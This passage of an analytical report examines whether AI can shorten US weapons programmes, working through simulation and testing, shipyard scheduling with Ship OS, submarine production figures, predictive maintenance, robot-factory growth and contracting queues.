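Simulation would be most useful for hypersonic missiles, but it is also hardest to validate for them. These missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way. At such speeds the air around the missile becomes hot enough to change chemically. The heat can also alter the missile's surface, which changes the airflow.

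Wind tunnels usually reproduce only some of these conditions at a time. Tunnels that reach the highest speeds and temperatures tend to run for a small fraction of a second, often with a small model. Other facilities can heat a piece of material for minutes but do not reproduce the airflow around a whole missile. Engineers combine the partial results in a simulation and then need test flights to check it. A flight needs a long, empty corridor and instruments along the route, and it usually destroys the missile. A programme can also run short of test missiles, as the Army and Navy did.

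Schmidt and Guertin cite a 2024 study in which the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that many emerging technologies need new test methods. Physical testing may not be possible for some of them, which forces testers to rely more on simulation. The board also wanted the Pentagon to validate those methods. But when engineers can run fewer physical tests, they depend more on the simulation and are less able to check it.

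AI can still help engineers learn more from physical tests. They could use a surrogate model to find the wind-tunnel conditions that would most reduce the uncertainty in a flight prediction, and after a flight they could compare the data with thousands of simulated flights within hours. The Air Force's hypersonic cruise missile programme is already building the records that such work needs. GAO reports that the programme's digital thread will hold simulations from a single detailed model of the missile, along with manufacturing data for every part that has a serial number. If a missile flies badly, engineers could look for a link to how a particular part was made.

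Better use of each test can save days on a crowded range, but sometimes the shortage is of aircraft and their instruments. Most of the F-35's realistic trials need eight fully equipped aircraft, and so many are out of service at any time that the programme has to plan and pay for 12. DOT&E expects that there will not be enough, and delays in funding and contracts have held up the modifications needed to equip them. Problems with work done at a desk, such as software, can also reduce the number of flights. In fiscal year 2023 the programme completed only 32 of 205 planned development flights of an upgraded version, and DOT&E blamed immature software, unstable electronics and slow modification of the aircraft.

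### Why testing has fallen behind development

Schmidt and Guertin argue that the Pentagon can now field software faster than it can test it, and that AI is widening the gap. Developers use AI to write and revise code, and the Navy has updated the combat software of ships at sea. Every update can break something that used to work. Weapons also increasingly depend on each other, so testing each one alone is no longer enough. Ten connected systems form 45 possible pairs, and 100 form 4,950. A change to one of the 100 could affect its links with the other 99, as well as combinations of three or more systems.

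This is close to what the sceptics predict, but Schmidt and Guertin don't conclude that testing must stay slow. They propose five remedies:

- Connect ranges and laboratories into a permanent digital test site, and check its models against data from live operations.
- Test software automatically whenever developers change it, and let troops try early versions that developers can withdraw.
- Use AI to write test cases, imitate an enemy's jamming or hacking, and pick out anomalies in the data.
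- Hire and train more testers who understand both software and combat.
- Keep the test office independent, and give programmes enough time and money for operational tests.

The F-35's 30R08 software illustrates what the second remedy might achieve. The programme planned three versions and needed at least 13. More than 45 months after the first test flight, it had still not released the software to ordinary units. In fiscal year 2025 the operational testers filed 17 deficiency reports on it, six of them in the most serious category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier releases, which DOT&E takes as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing. Regression testing repeats old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. A computer can do much of it overnight, and AI is well suited to writing the tests. If the developers had caught those faults first, pilots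 would have spent less time finding them in the air.

The first remedy is slower, as the Joint Simulation Environment shows. Schmidt and Guertin themselves say that simulation cannot yet fully replace live trials, and that the automated tools for realistic testing are still close to prototypes. They worry that small errors in a model will produce good results for weapons that then fail in combat. They also object that the Pentagon has sharply cut its independent test office just as the work is growing. As former heads of that office, they are obviously attached to it, but the objection follows from their argument, because the automated tools must be checked before anyone can rely on them and fewer people are now available to check them.

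The paper doesn't estimate how much time the five remedies would save. It is also mostly about software and networks, where a test can be nearly free to run once somebody has written it. An engineer can repeat a software test 10,000 times in a night. The case is weaker for a rocket motor, because each firing uses up a motor.

### What would settle the question

Useful evidence would show, for each programme, how many physical tests it planned and held, how many months simulation saved, and how many serious faults appeared later in service. The months saved should be net of the time spent building and validating the simulation, because otherwise the F-35's simulation would appear to have succeeded in less than a month.

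The number of faults found after fielding matters as much as the time saved. Suppose a missile programme conducts 24 test firings, and units find five serious faults in the first three years of service. A similar programme uses AI and simulation, conducts 16 firings and finishes eight months sooner. If its units also find about five serious faults over the same period, simulation has replaced eight firings. If they find 12, troops have probably found faults that testing should have caught.

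Comparing one pair of programmes would prove little, because results vary by chance and some weapons are harder to build than others. With 20 or 30 programmes, analysts could compare upgrades with upgrades and new designs with new designs, and they should expect simulation to do better with the upgrades. If it saved as many months on new designs as on upgrades, without more faults in service, sceptics would lose one of their best arguments.

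## Whether AI can speed production and supply

After a weapon passes its tests, a factory has to make it in quantity. The thinking work in production is scheduling, writing work instructions, keeping parts lists and recording inspections. The physical work is machining, casting, curing, welding and assembly, and software can only help with it by telling people and machines what to do and when. The physical work also depends on the thinking work, since a wrong instruction can spoil a weld and a late one keeps the welder waiting.

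### How AI scheduling works

A scheduling program takes a list of jobs and, for each job, the steps, how long each step takes, which machine or crew does it, and what has to happen first. It puts the jobs in some order, calculates when the last one would finish, changes the order a little and keeps the change if the result is better. It usually can't try every order, because even 20 jobs can be arranged in about 2.4 billion billion ways. Machine learning helps by predicting how long steps will really take, or by steering the search towards orders that are likely to be good.

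The program is designed to keep the scarcest machine or crew busy. Suppose three missile parts need machining and then heat treatment, and the milling machine and furnace each handle one part at a time.

| Part | Machining | Furnace |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| B | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| C | 4 hours | 4 hours |

If workers make the parts in the order A, B, C, the furnace is idle for the first six hours and the last part is finished after 18. The order B, C, A takes 14 hours. No order can be faster, because the furnace work takes 12 hours and can't start until the first part has spent at least two hours on the milling machine.

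Over a longer period, scheduling software helps most in a poorly run factory where the furnace is often idle. If the furnace is in use for a fraction u of the available time, perfect scheduling can multiply output by at most 1/u. Output could rise by a third if the furnace is busy 75% of the time, but by only about 5% if it is busy 95% of the time. To produce more than that, by the minimum rule for throughput, the factory needs a second furnace or a shorter heat treatment.

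### When a faster plan saves time

Suppose a planner needs 160 hours, or four working weeks, to plan a submarine hull section that takes 40 weeks to build, and an AI system cuts the planning to 10 minutes. If the workers used to wait for the plan, they now finish four weeks sooner. If the planner used to write it while they were busy with the previous section, they finish on the same day as before, and the AI system saves only four weeks of the planner's time.

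Faster planning saves months only if work repeatedly stops to wait for plans. If late parts force the yard to replan six times, and workers wait four weeks each time, then almost instant planning saves 24 weeks. Faster planning might also change how the yard works. A manager who has to wait four weeks for a new plan will probably keep using the old one and sort out the conflicts by telephone. If a new plan took 10 minutes, the manager could replan every morning.

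### Ship OS

The 160 hours come from a trial of Ship OS, a Palantir software system that gathers data from shipyards and suppliers to find bottlenecks. The Navy announced in December 2025 that it would spend $448 million on the system. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025) gives two trial results. At General Dynamics Electric Boat, one of the two yards that build American nuclear submarines, schedule planning fell from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which repairs submarines, material reviews fell from weeks to under an hour.

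The Navy cites no outside measurement of either result, and it doesn't say how often staff used to make the 160-hour plan or whether anyone was waiting for it. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain with AI* reports that, by the Navy's account, the early trials saved hundreds of hours of labour in scheduling and material reviews. That is tiny for an industry that works tens of millions of hours a year on submarines, so the trials matter only if the faster plans also kept other people from waiting.

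The Portsmouth result may be the more important one. The Navy doesn't define a material review, but in manufacturing the term usually means deciding whether a part that misses its specification can be used, repaired or scrapped. The part can't go into the submarine until someone decides. If reviews often held up parts that workers needed, cutting review time from weeks to an hour would remove nearly all of that delay.

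The contract should eventually produce better evidence than the trials. Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025) reports that the contract lasts two years, aims to reach 100 suppliers and ties much of Palantir's pay to results, such as delivering a valve in 10 months instead of 12. After two years the companies are supposed to pay for the software themselves, and they will know better than anyone whether it is worth the money. But delivering a valve two months early speeds up a submarine only if the yard was waiting for that valve.

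#### Submarine output by late 2026

Before Ship OS, the yards were building Virginia-class attack submarines at about one a year, half the rate the Navy wants. Two of the submarines reached the Navy in 2025, both more than three years late. GAO blamed the slow pace on late deliveries of material and a shortage of experienced workers. Software that finds late suppliers directly addresses the late deliveries, but it can help with the labor shortage only by making better use of the workers a yard already has.

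US submarine output had barely changed by the autumn of 2026. HeadTopics' *US Virginia-class submarine production stays at 1.1 per year despite AUKUS claims*, a repost of an Australian newspaper report, cites a Pentagon official and another person briefed on the figures. They put the average rate for the September quarter at 1.1 submarines a year, the same as before. Australia, which plans to buy some of these submarines, disputes this, and the head of its submarine agency says the rate rose 10% during the year. A 10% rise from 1.1 is only about 1.2, so the two accounts differ little. CDR Salamander's *The Next Generation of Shipyards* (2026) reports that Chris Brose, an executive at the weapons company Anduril, also puts the rate at around 1.2. Anduril is building a plant to make submarine parts, so it gains if people think the shortage is serious.

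Other measures improved more. Construction hours rose from 22 million to nearly 29 million in a year, according to a Navy presentation cited in *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%* (Gossrow, 2026). The first Columbia-class submarine is back on track for delivery in 2028 after work rates more than doubled, according to *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (Gossrow, 2026).

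| Measure | Earlier figure | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia-class output | About 1 a year (June 2025) | 1.1 to 1.2 a year |
| Submarine construction hours | 22 million (2025) | Nearly 29 million |
| First Columbia-class submarine | Delivery expected in March 2029 | Delivery expected in 2028 |

Hours are an input, and they rose by about 32% while output hardly changed, perhaps because new workers are slower, and perhaps because submarines take years to build and this year's extra work will show up in later deliveries. Counting deliveries over a short period can overstate recent progress. The Navy commissioned two Virginia-class submarines in early 2026 and expects two more within weeks. That would make four in 14 months, a rate of more than three a year, but the yards did most of the work on them long before Ship OS.

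Ship OS had no visible effect on deliveries within a year of its announcement. This is unsurprising, because suppliers such as Keel, which makes metal parts for the nuclear fleet, first had to connect their own systems to Palantir's. It will also be hard to tell how much of any later improvement is due to the software. HII (2026), which owns the other submarine yard, says throughput in its shipyards rose by 14% in 2025, mostly before the main rollout, and it is aiming for almost the same increase, 15%, in 2026. Its strategy is to hire and keep workers, buy better equipment (including "physical AI") and send more than two million hours of work to outside firms.

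The Columbia recovery is an example of what a better plan can do, though people rather than AI seem to have devised this one. GAO reports that the shipbuilders sent all the submarine's major components to Electric Boat's yard in Groton, Connecticut, by November 2025, because workers there had too little to do. Like the reordered furnace jobs, this put idle capacity to use. But a hull has less room for workers as it fills with equipment, and GAO warns that finishing components out of sequence can cause large delays.

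#### Why shipbuilders want fewer new designs

AI could slow production if easier design leads to more changes. In *US Navy’s 'Sub Tsar' Unveils Four-Pillar Plan to Accelerate Submarine Deliveries* (Willett, 2026), Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who runs the Navy's submarine programmes, says he has ordered "pencils down" on changes to the Virginia class. Engineers may still move a pipe hanger to make it fit, but he must personally approve any larger change, which has to be necessary for safety or operations. Every change requires new drawings, new instructions and possibly new parts, and workers may have to remove something they have already installed. A shipyard would therefore do well to ignore most of the slightly better parts that an AI system might design.

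Gaucher also wants the next attack submarine to be easier to build, even if it performs somewhat worse. An AI system that could compare how many hours thousands of layouts would take to weld might help a great deal. But the Navy doesn't expect to buy the first one until 2040. Faster design does little for the submarines it is building now, apart from providing quicker answers when something doesn't fit.

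### Inspection and the next bottleneck

AI and machines are already used together in inspection. Gecko Robotics, which makes inspection robots and the software that reads their data, says its technology has cut the time to inspect forged parts by up to 90% for customers in the defence industry. The claim, reported in MarineLink's *Gecko Robotics, Anduril to Accelerate American Shipbuilding with Robotics, AI*, is the company's own and does not include how many extra parts were delivered.

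A part that spends 190 days in forging and machining and 10 in inspection would be finished nine days sooner, a saving of less than 5%. The saving is much bigger if machined parts pile up because there are too few inspectors. Gecko says people with no experience in this kind of testing become productive after as little as an hour of training. If that is true, the software relieves a shortage of skilled workers, one of the two causes GAO gives for slow submarine production.

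Producing one component faster may not get a weapon fielded sooner if other parts are late. The Navy had to store radars because its ships weren't ready for them. Similarly, a missile maker that used AI to double its output of seekers, the part that finds the target, could end up storing the extra seekers if it couldn't get more rocket motors.

### Spare parts and weak suppliers

AI can help with supply mainly by forecasting which parts will fail, identifying suppliers that are about to deliver late, and suggesting substitutes.

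Predictive maintenance means replacing a part when data suggest it will soon fail, instead of on a fixed date or after it breaks. Sensors record things like vibration, temperature and oil pressure. A model learns which patterns came before past failures and estimates the chance that each part in use will fail within, say, a month.

Even a good model for predicting failures raises many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 pumps and 20 of them will fail next month. A model that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy pumps will correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag 49, so about three out of four alarms are false. Replacing every flagged pump may still be worthwhile if pumps are cheap and a failure would force a submarine to come home, but not if each replacement takes a week in dry dock.

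The model also needs records of many failures, which the armed forces have often not kept. Steckler cites a Navy technology officer who said the service was capturing "miniscule percentages" of the data its warships produce. In 2022, GAO found that the US services had made limited progress in adopting predictive maintenance, long after the Pentagon had told them to, and that they did not consistently measure its results. ExecutiveBiz's *Air, Fathom Seek to Transform Navy Maintenance Capabilities* describes a new product that would forecast demand for parts, search technical manuals and find alternative vendors, but the companies gave no results.

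A forecast is also of little use if it comes too late to order the part in time. If a valve takes 12 months to arrive and no spare is in stock, two weeks' warning that it will fail shortens the crew's wait by only two weeks. AI can help decide which spares to buy, but somebody still has to pay for them, and a factory has to make them.

#### Thousands of suppliers

The submarine industry has about 27,000 suppliers, and a single missing part can delay a compartment. If a job needs 1,000 parts and each has a 99.9% chance of arriving on time, the chance that they all do is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each part has a 99% chance, it is less than one in 20,000. This calculation assumes that delays are independent, but a shortage of one alloy might delay many parts at once. Nobody can watch that many firms closely, so software that picked out the 20 most likely to be late could be very useful if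 the buyer could then act, for example by lending a supplier money to hire a second shift.

Software can compare specifications and suggest a different part, or another firm that could make the same one. The Navy then has to certify the firm. Gossrow reports that administrative reforms have cut certification times by up to 60% in some areas. Sometimes no substitute exists. Steckler argues that the United States could not mass-produce autonomous drones without alternatives to Chinese components, and that nobody yet makes those alternatives. An AI system might identify the problem quickly, but someone would still have to build factories to make the parts.

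#### Keeping old weapons working

Better maintenance gives a navy more submarines that can sail this year, but it doesn't make a new type enter service sooner. The two are easy to confuse in official announcements. Of the 10 submarines that the US Navy said had entered or returned to service in the past year, only two were new. Six had finished scheduled maintenance, and the other two had finished the repairs and adjustments that follow a new submarine's first period at sea.

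Maintenance may still be the faster way to get more usable weapons. The Navy reported that days of submarine maintenance delay fell by more than 40%. The Vanguard USA's *Navy Says Submarine Maintenance Delays Fell Over 40% in FY26* notes that outlets gave different figures for the same speech. In one version, delays fell from about 1,400 days in fiscal 2025 to 780 in fiscal 2026, and in the other, from 800 to about 500. The first version better fits Gaucher's statement that the fall was more than 40%, since it is a fall of 44% and the second is slightly under 40%.

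On those figures, the Navy gained 620 submarine-days in a year, equivalent to having 1.7 extra submarines for that year. Shipyards were building only 1.1 or 1.2 new submarines a year, although each new one lasts for decades. Gaucher gave much of the credit to spare parts that the Navy had bought over several years. But The Vanguard USA also cites a GAO finding that public shipyards finished only 11% of submarine maintenance periods on schedule between fiscal 2016 and 2025.

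Maintenance and new construction can also compete for parts. A valve that goes into an old submarine isn't available for a new one, so an accurate forecast of failures might help both by letting the supplier know early how many to make. Good forecasts could also help units reach initial capability with a new weapon. But at that stage a forecasting model would have almost no failures to learn from, the same problem simulation has with a missile that has never flown.

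### The argument for an industrial explosion

Scheduling, inspection and forecasting help people get more out of the factories they have, but the strong form of the rejoinder depends on more than that. In the hypothetical 144-month programme, building, firing and manufacturing had to go 6 to 13 times faster to achieve a tenfold speed-up. Supporters of the rejoinder expect robots to make this possible.

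Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, give the most detailed version of this view in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could transform the physical economy through a feedback loop in which robots build factories that build more robots. Aschenbrenner expects something similar but says less about how it would happen. Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages.

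| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Their estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed labour | People who follow instructions from AI | Ten times as much physical output within a few years |
| Robot factories | Robots that AI controls | Robots and factories double about once a year |
| Nanotechnology | Machines at a very small scale | Machines copy themselves in days or weeks |

The first stage needs no new robots. An AI system that watched through a headset could tell an untrained person which bolt to tighten and stop them from making a mistake. Gecko's claim about inspectors with an hour's training is a small example of this. If AI had also taken over many office jobs, a lot of people would be looking for other work. Three times as many workers, each producing a little over three times as much, would give ten times the output.

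The estimate for the second stage assumes that AI can do all the thinking work and that physical technology is roughly what exists today. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would grow about 1,000-fold in a decade. The third stage is much more speculative. Davidson and Hadshar base their estimate for it partly on how fast living things reproduce and partly on experience curves, which describe how a product's cost falls as people make more of it. No factory today works this way, so the first two stages matter more for a weapons programme in the next ten years.

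### Factory robots now

The number of robots is growing far more slowly today. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate the number doubles about every eight years. This doesn't refute Davidson and Hadshar, because most of these robots are arms that repeat one task in a fixed place, and factories buy only enough of them to do those tasks. A robot that could do nearly any factory job would have many more buyers. But doubling every year would still be a huge change from current growth.

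Robots are also hard to use in shipyards and missile plants. Engineers can spend months setting up a robot for one weld in a car factory because the factory makes hundreds of thousands of nearly identical vehicles. A submarine yard makes only one or two vessels a year, and a welder may have to lie on their side between two pipes. HII plans to speed up output by using physical AI, hiring more workers and raising pay, which suggests it doesn't expect robots to replace most of its workers soon.

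How long this lasts depends partly on how much computing a robot needs. Bara cites estimates that skilled movement takes between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, against 10¹¹ to 10¹³ for reasoning with a language model. Movement therefore needs between 100 and 10 million times as much computing. His example, in which AI takes over physical work after 92 years, uses the top of that range. If the gap were only a hundredfold, the wait would be about 35 years at the same rate of growth in computing, or about 10 if computing power doubled every year. The estimates are much too rough to show which of these figures is right, and better robot software could change them again.

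### Objections to the explosion

A robot factory can copy itself only if it can get everything that goes into a copy. Robots need motors, bearings, magnets, chips and batteries, and the factory needs machine tools, which cut metal to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Suppose robots double every year but machine tools double only every three years. After three years there are eight times as many robots but only twice as many machine tools, so a factory that needs both in fixed proportion has only doubled its output. Supporters can reply that the spare robots would make machine tools. That is a good reply where labour limits production, but a weaker one where the limit is an ore or a chemical that only a few plants in the world can refine.

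Steckler's point about Chinese drone parts also applies to robots, which use many of the same parts. But drones also show how fast physical production can grow. Russia and Ukraine make millions of unmanned systems a year, most of them cheap machines that a pilot steers by video, and they reached that scale without general-purpose robots. Simple products, plenty of money and the pressure of war were enough. The same pressure would speed up submarine production less.

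Energy is another limit, and Aschenbrenner himself complains about how long American power projects take to get permits. Skilled workers are also scarce at the start, when there are few robots and people have to install and repair them. Instructions from AI might ease that shortage. But only so many people can work inside a hull at once, so ten times as many workers would not build one submarine ten times faster.

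#### The first factories

Exponential growth that starts small takes time to matter, and the first factories take years to build. In October 2026 Anduril said it would invest $3.7 billion in a plant near Baltimore to make submarine components, and the Navy awarded it a contract worth up to $2.9 billion for the parts. Gomes and Tiwary (2026) report in *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production* that the plant should be running by the end of the decade. Anduril promotes it as a new kind of shipyard built around software, but still expects it to create 3,100 direct jobs.

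Suppose a state starts building a robot-run missile plant today and finishes it in four years. The plant starts at a tenth of the country's present missile output, and its capacity then doubles every year.

| Years from today | Robot plants' output, as a share of present output |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 7 | 80% |
| 8 | 160% |
| 12 | 2,560% |

For seven years the old factories make more missiles than the robots do. Five years after that, the robots make more than 25 times today's output. Someone who expects a war in five years could reasonably ignore this growth even if they were sure it was coming, but someone planning a submarine that will serve until the 2080s would have to take it into account. The four years of building could shrink if AI had already sped up construction, or if the state converted an existing car factory.

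#### Output and waiting time

Robot factories would increase throughput more than they would shorten lead time, because each rocket motor still has to cure in an oven for as long as the chemistry requires. If a new missile's critical path includes six months of curing, ageing and other processes that cannot be sped up, adding robots would not shorten those six months.

Robots could shorten steps that depend on working hours. A crew on a single shift works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a robot working nonstop at a person's pace would finish the same job in about a quarter of the time, apart from repairs. This roughly fourfold gain is most of the sixfold speed-up that the strong form needs in the easier of its two cases, which assumes no delays for contracts or approvals. A yard could also run three shifts if it could hire enough people. But the gain applies only to steps that used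 to stop at night, and furnaces and ovens often run around the clock already.

### What would settle the point

For planning software, the useful figure is how long people and machines wait. Ship OS offers a good chance to measure this because its 100 suppliers probably won't all start using it at once. The Navy could compare late deliveries from firms that joined early with those from similar firms that joined later, over the same months. If the early firms improved faster, higher wages and extra funding across the industry would not easily explain the difference. It would also help to know how many suppliers keep paying for the software when the Navy stops.

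Submarine deliveries will take longer to show whether AI can speed production. The Navy wants two Virginia-class submarines and one Columbia-class submarine a year by about 2032. Reaching that target would show that production can speed up, but if it took 30% more workers and several new plants, those would account for most of the increase. Output per hour of work would be a better test of AI's contribution.

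The strong claim, that physical production is not a fixed limit, should be tested by whether robots can copy a factory. If robots in one factory built most of a second, including its machine tools, that would be important evidence even if it took three years. If the second factory then built a third in about a year, with few people and no scarce imported parts, it would be hard to keep treating physical production as a fixed limit. A factory can use millions of robots that fold laundry or stack boxes and still wait a year for a valve, so robots with those skills are much weaker evidence.

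## Whether AI can speed contracts, reviews and approvals

A factory usually can't start making a missile until a government has signed a contract for it, and the paperwork behind that contract can take most of a year. Much of it is thinking work, which AI might do faster. But a document often waits for weeks to get a few hours of work. A lawyer might need four hours to review a draft but return it after three weeks because other drafts came first. If AI halved the review time, the draft would come back two hours sooner, unless the queue also got shorter.

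### One contract from request to award

The table shows a hypothetical contract for a missile seeker, with several companies competing. The process takes 300 days, and officials work on it for 40 of those days.

| Step | Total days | Days of work | What the officials wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the requirement and tender | 60 | 15 | Comments from engineers, users and budget staff |
| Legal and management review | 40 | 4 | Reviewers who are busy with other cases |
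| Bidding period | 45 | 1 | Companies writing their bids |
| Evaluating the bids | 70 | 12 | Technical experts and price auditors |
| Negotiation and revised bids | 45 | 6 | Companies' answers and new prices |
| Final approval and funding | 40 | 2 | A senior official's signature and the release of money |
| Whole award | 300 | 40 | |

If AI did all the work ten times faster, the work would take four days instead of 40, and the award would take 264 days instead of 300. The whole process would be only 1.14 times as fast, because the 260 days of waiting would stay the same.

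AI can help most with drafting, legal review and evaluation, which are mostly reading, writing and comparing documents. It can do less to shorten the bidding period, because procurement rules often set a minimum length and companies need time to get prices from their suppliers. If bidders also used AI, a government might be able to give them less time.

Funding depends on the budget calendar. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, quotes a speaker at a 2026 conference: "If you can't get a budget on time, you can't write a contract." Even with a budget, only about 20% of procurement dollars in any year are available for new purchases, the newsletter *Keeping Score on Procurement Reform* estimates. Faster awards would let the Pentagon start those purchases earlier in the year but wouldn't provide money for more.

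Signing a contract requires a named official's judgment. Even after it is signed, a losing bidder can protest, for instance to the Government Accountability Office, which has up to 100 days to decide. Work on the contract usually stops in the meantime. AI could help the government's lawyers prepare their response, but the law sets the time limit.

Congress can change the procurement steps that are set by law. *National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2026 Emphasizes Reforms, Speed, and Efficiencies* (Berger, Vera and Johnson, 2026) describes major changes to US defence procurement that became law in December 2025 and are meant to make it faster. If contracts are awarded faster over the next few years, some of the speedup may come from these changes rather than from AI.

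### Why waiting can fall faster than work

The figure of 264 days assumes that faster work leaves the queues alone. When reviewers are overloaded, that assumption is probably wrong.

Suppose a lawyer receives a new case every five days on average and needs 4.5 days for each, so she is busy 90% of the time. Cases arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others, so a backlog forms whenever several arrive together. If u is the share of time she is busy, a standard formula from the mathematics of queues gives the average wait before she starts on a case:

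average wait = u / (1 − u) × average time per case

At 90%, this is 9 × 4.5, or 40.5 days. The next table shows what happens if AI reduces the work in each case.

| Work per case | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 days | 90% | 40.5 days |
| 4.05 days (10% less) | 81% | 17 days |
| 3.6 days (20% less) | 72% | 9 days |
| 2.25 days (50% less) | 45% | 2 days |

Cutting the lawyer's work by 20% cuts the wait by 77%, because she can clear a backlog only in her spare working hours, which grow from 10% to 28% of her time.

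In the seeker contract, officials wait 139 days for colleagues during drafting, review and evaluation. If all those colleagues were as busy as the lawyer, cutting everyone's work by 20% would reduce that wait to about 32 days. With the 32 days of work that remain and the other 121 days of waiting, the award would take about 185 days. A tool that cut work by 20% and shortened the queues would therefore save over three times as many days as one that made the work ten times faster but left the queues unchanged.

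This result is close to the best case. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, vary widely in length and are handled in order. A reviewer who was busy only half the time would already have had a short queue. Some waits, such as three weeks until a review board's next meeting, aren't queues.

Some evidence suggests that queues matter in contracting offices. GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2018) surveyed contracting officials about what shortens the time to award, and one factor was a decision to make the contract an office priority. Priority doesn't reduce the work, so it probably helps by moving a case ahead of others, which then wait longer. AI could shorten the wait for all cases.

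### How long US defence awards take

The best official figures on how long contracting takes come from GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024), which covers about 235,000 awards worth more than $250,000 each in fiscal years 2019 to 2022. GAO measured the time from when the tender was released to when the contract was signed.

| Award | Fiscal years | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| All awards | 2022 | 32 |
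| $50 million or more | 2022 | 255 |
| Weapons and ammunition | 2019–22 | 103 |
| Research and development | 2019–22 | 137 |
| Standalone contracts of $250 million or more | 2019–22 | 322 |

The Pentagon's overall median time fell from 41 days to 32 over the four years, but that figure mostly reflects small orders. For awards of all kinds worth $50 million or more, which are fewer than one in 20, the median rose from 185 days to 255.

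Contract times also vary widely around the medians. In its 2018 report, GAO examined 129 contracts related to weapon systems and found that the time from tender to award ranged from less than a month to over four years. It found no pattern by contract value in that small sample.

An award that takes 255 days accounts for about 6% of a 12-year programme. That is too little to explain why weapons take so long, although a programme may need several large contracts in sequence, and the official figure leaves out the time before the tender. In the seeker example, GAO would count only 200 of the 300 days, leaving out the 100 days of drafting and early review, where AI might help a lot.

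The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the US forces, placed almost 90% of its orders above $250,000 on the same day it requested them, often with the help of computer automation. GAO explains that these orders fall under existing contracts that settle the general terms. The agency still took a median of 161 days to award new contracts of that kind. One long wait for such a contract avoids thousands of later ones, which works well for spare parts and repeat purchases. This helps less with a new missile, because nobody has yet agreed on what to build or what it should cost.

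### What AI tools do in contracting

By June 2026, 1.5 million people were using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The users include contracting officers, but the number of users isn't evidence that contracts are being awarded sooner.

*Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery* (Christ, 2026) describes Army tools that prepare requirements packages, the documents that set out what the government is buying and how the purchase complies with the law. A package can run to hundreds of pages. When someone changes a requirement on one page, the tools update the rest to match, and contracting staff check the result. The Army reports that this can cut preparation from weeks to hours, or in some cases minutes.

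Consistency may matter more than the time saved in drafting, because contradictions in a tender lead bidders to ask more questions and sometimes to protest. But the evidence so far is limited. One Army office used a prototype for two supply contracts in fiscal year 2025, and three contracting centres began testing the tools in January 2026. Users still had to download the finished files and move them into the contracting system by hand.

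Other reports also concern single tasks. At a technology event, an Air Force procurement analyst said that AI had cut risk assessments from days to two or three hours, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying that AI can draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time. A more modest article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes simple automation that cuts one contracting task from 30 minutes to five, and warns that AI is no "silver bullet" for whole processes.

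| Task | Before | With AI or automation |
|---|---|---|
| Army requirements package | Weeks | Hours or minutes |
| Air Force risk assessment | Days | Two to three hours |
| Report to Congress | 200 hours | Five hours |
| One contracting task | 30 minutes | Five minutes |

All four figures come from people inside the organisations that use the tools, and one is for a report to Congress rather than a contract. None is a measured change in the time to award a contract. The figures are good evidence that AI can do the paperwork quickly, but they don't show how long a file then waits for somebody to read it.

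*Augmented Acquisition* (Haroun, 2026), a paper by the software company Eudia, reports on a trial with an Air Force contracting squadron in Türkiye. The company's tool checks human-written documents for missing clauses, wrong citations and weak justifications. Haroun, Eudia's chief executive, and his colleagues estimate that it could cut award times by 31% for simple purchases and 43% for complex competitions.

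These are a vendor's projections after about five months, and the paper gives the average saving as 31% in one place and 34% in another. The larger estimate, a 43% cut, is also hard to explain by faster work alone. The Air Force Test Center, which Haroun uses for comparison, allows 240 days for a competitive award, so that cut would save 103 days. If working time were as small a share as in the seeker contract, even eliminating it would save only 32 days. The rest would have to come from shorter queues or less rework. Both are plausible but need measuring.

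### Security approvals for software

Software needs another approval before it can run on a military network. An official has to accept its security risks, usually after reading documents that describe its protections and any test results.

In *Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI*, Lavelle (2025) expects these approvals to become the main bottleneck as AI makes software easier to write. When a Navy aviator asked him for a program to plan flights against manoeuvring submarines, he used AI to send back a working version in under four hours. A first version would previously have taken a couple of weeks. If hundreds of people did the same, security reviewers would have far more programs to examine.

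Suppose an office can review 50 programs a year and developers now submit 40. If AI raises submissions to 400 a year, the backlog will grow by 350 a year unless the office speeds up. To keep up, it would have to review eight times as many programs a year as it can now.

The Pentagon is trying to rebuild this process through its Software Fast Track Initiative. Lavelle calls it a promising foundation but gives no approval times. He thinks AI is very good at writing compliance documents, which could save developers weeks. But a document can describe protections perfectly while the code contains a vulnerability. If the reviewer has to examine the code, better paperwork only gets the program into the review queue sooner. He therefore wants AI that reviews the code itself and finds vulnerabilities better than existing tools.

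His own program shows that AI can reduce the work of writing code while increasing the work of checking it. He says he would normally have written five end-to-end tests, but he needed 30 before he trusted the AI's code. He also thought that AI models probably introduced more vulnerabilities than the average person. That was in June 2025, and newer models may be better. A computer can repeat the 30 tests in moments, so the extra checking took him much less time than the AI saved. Checking might take longer for software that guides a missile, because somebody also has to show that the tests cover the right dangers.

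### Fewer people in programme offices

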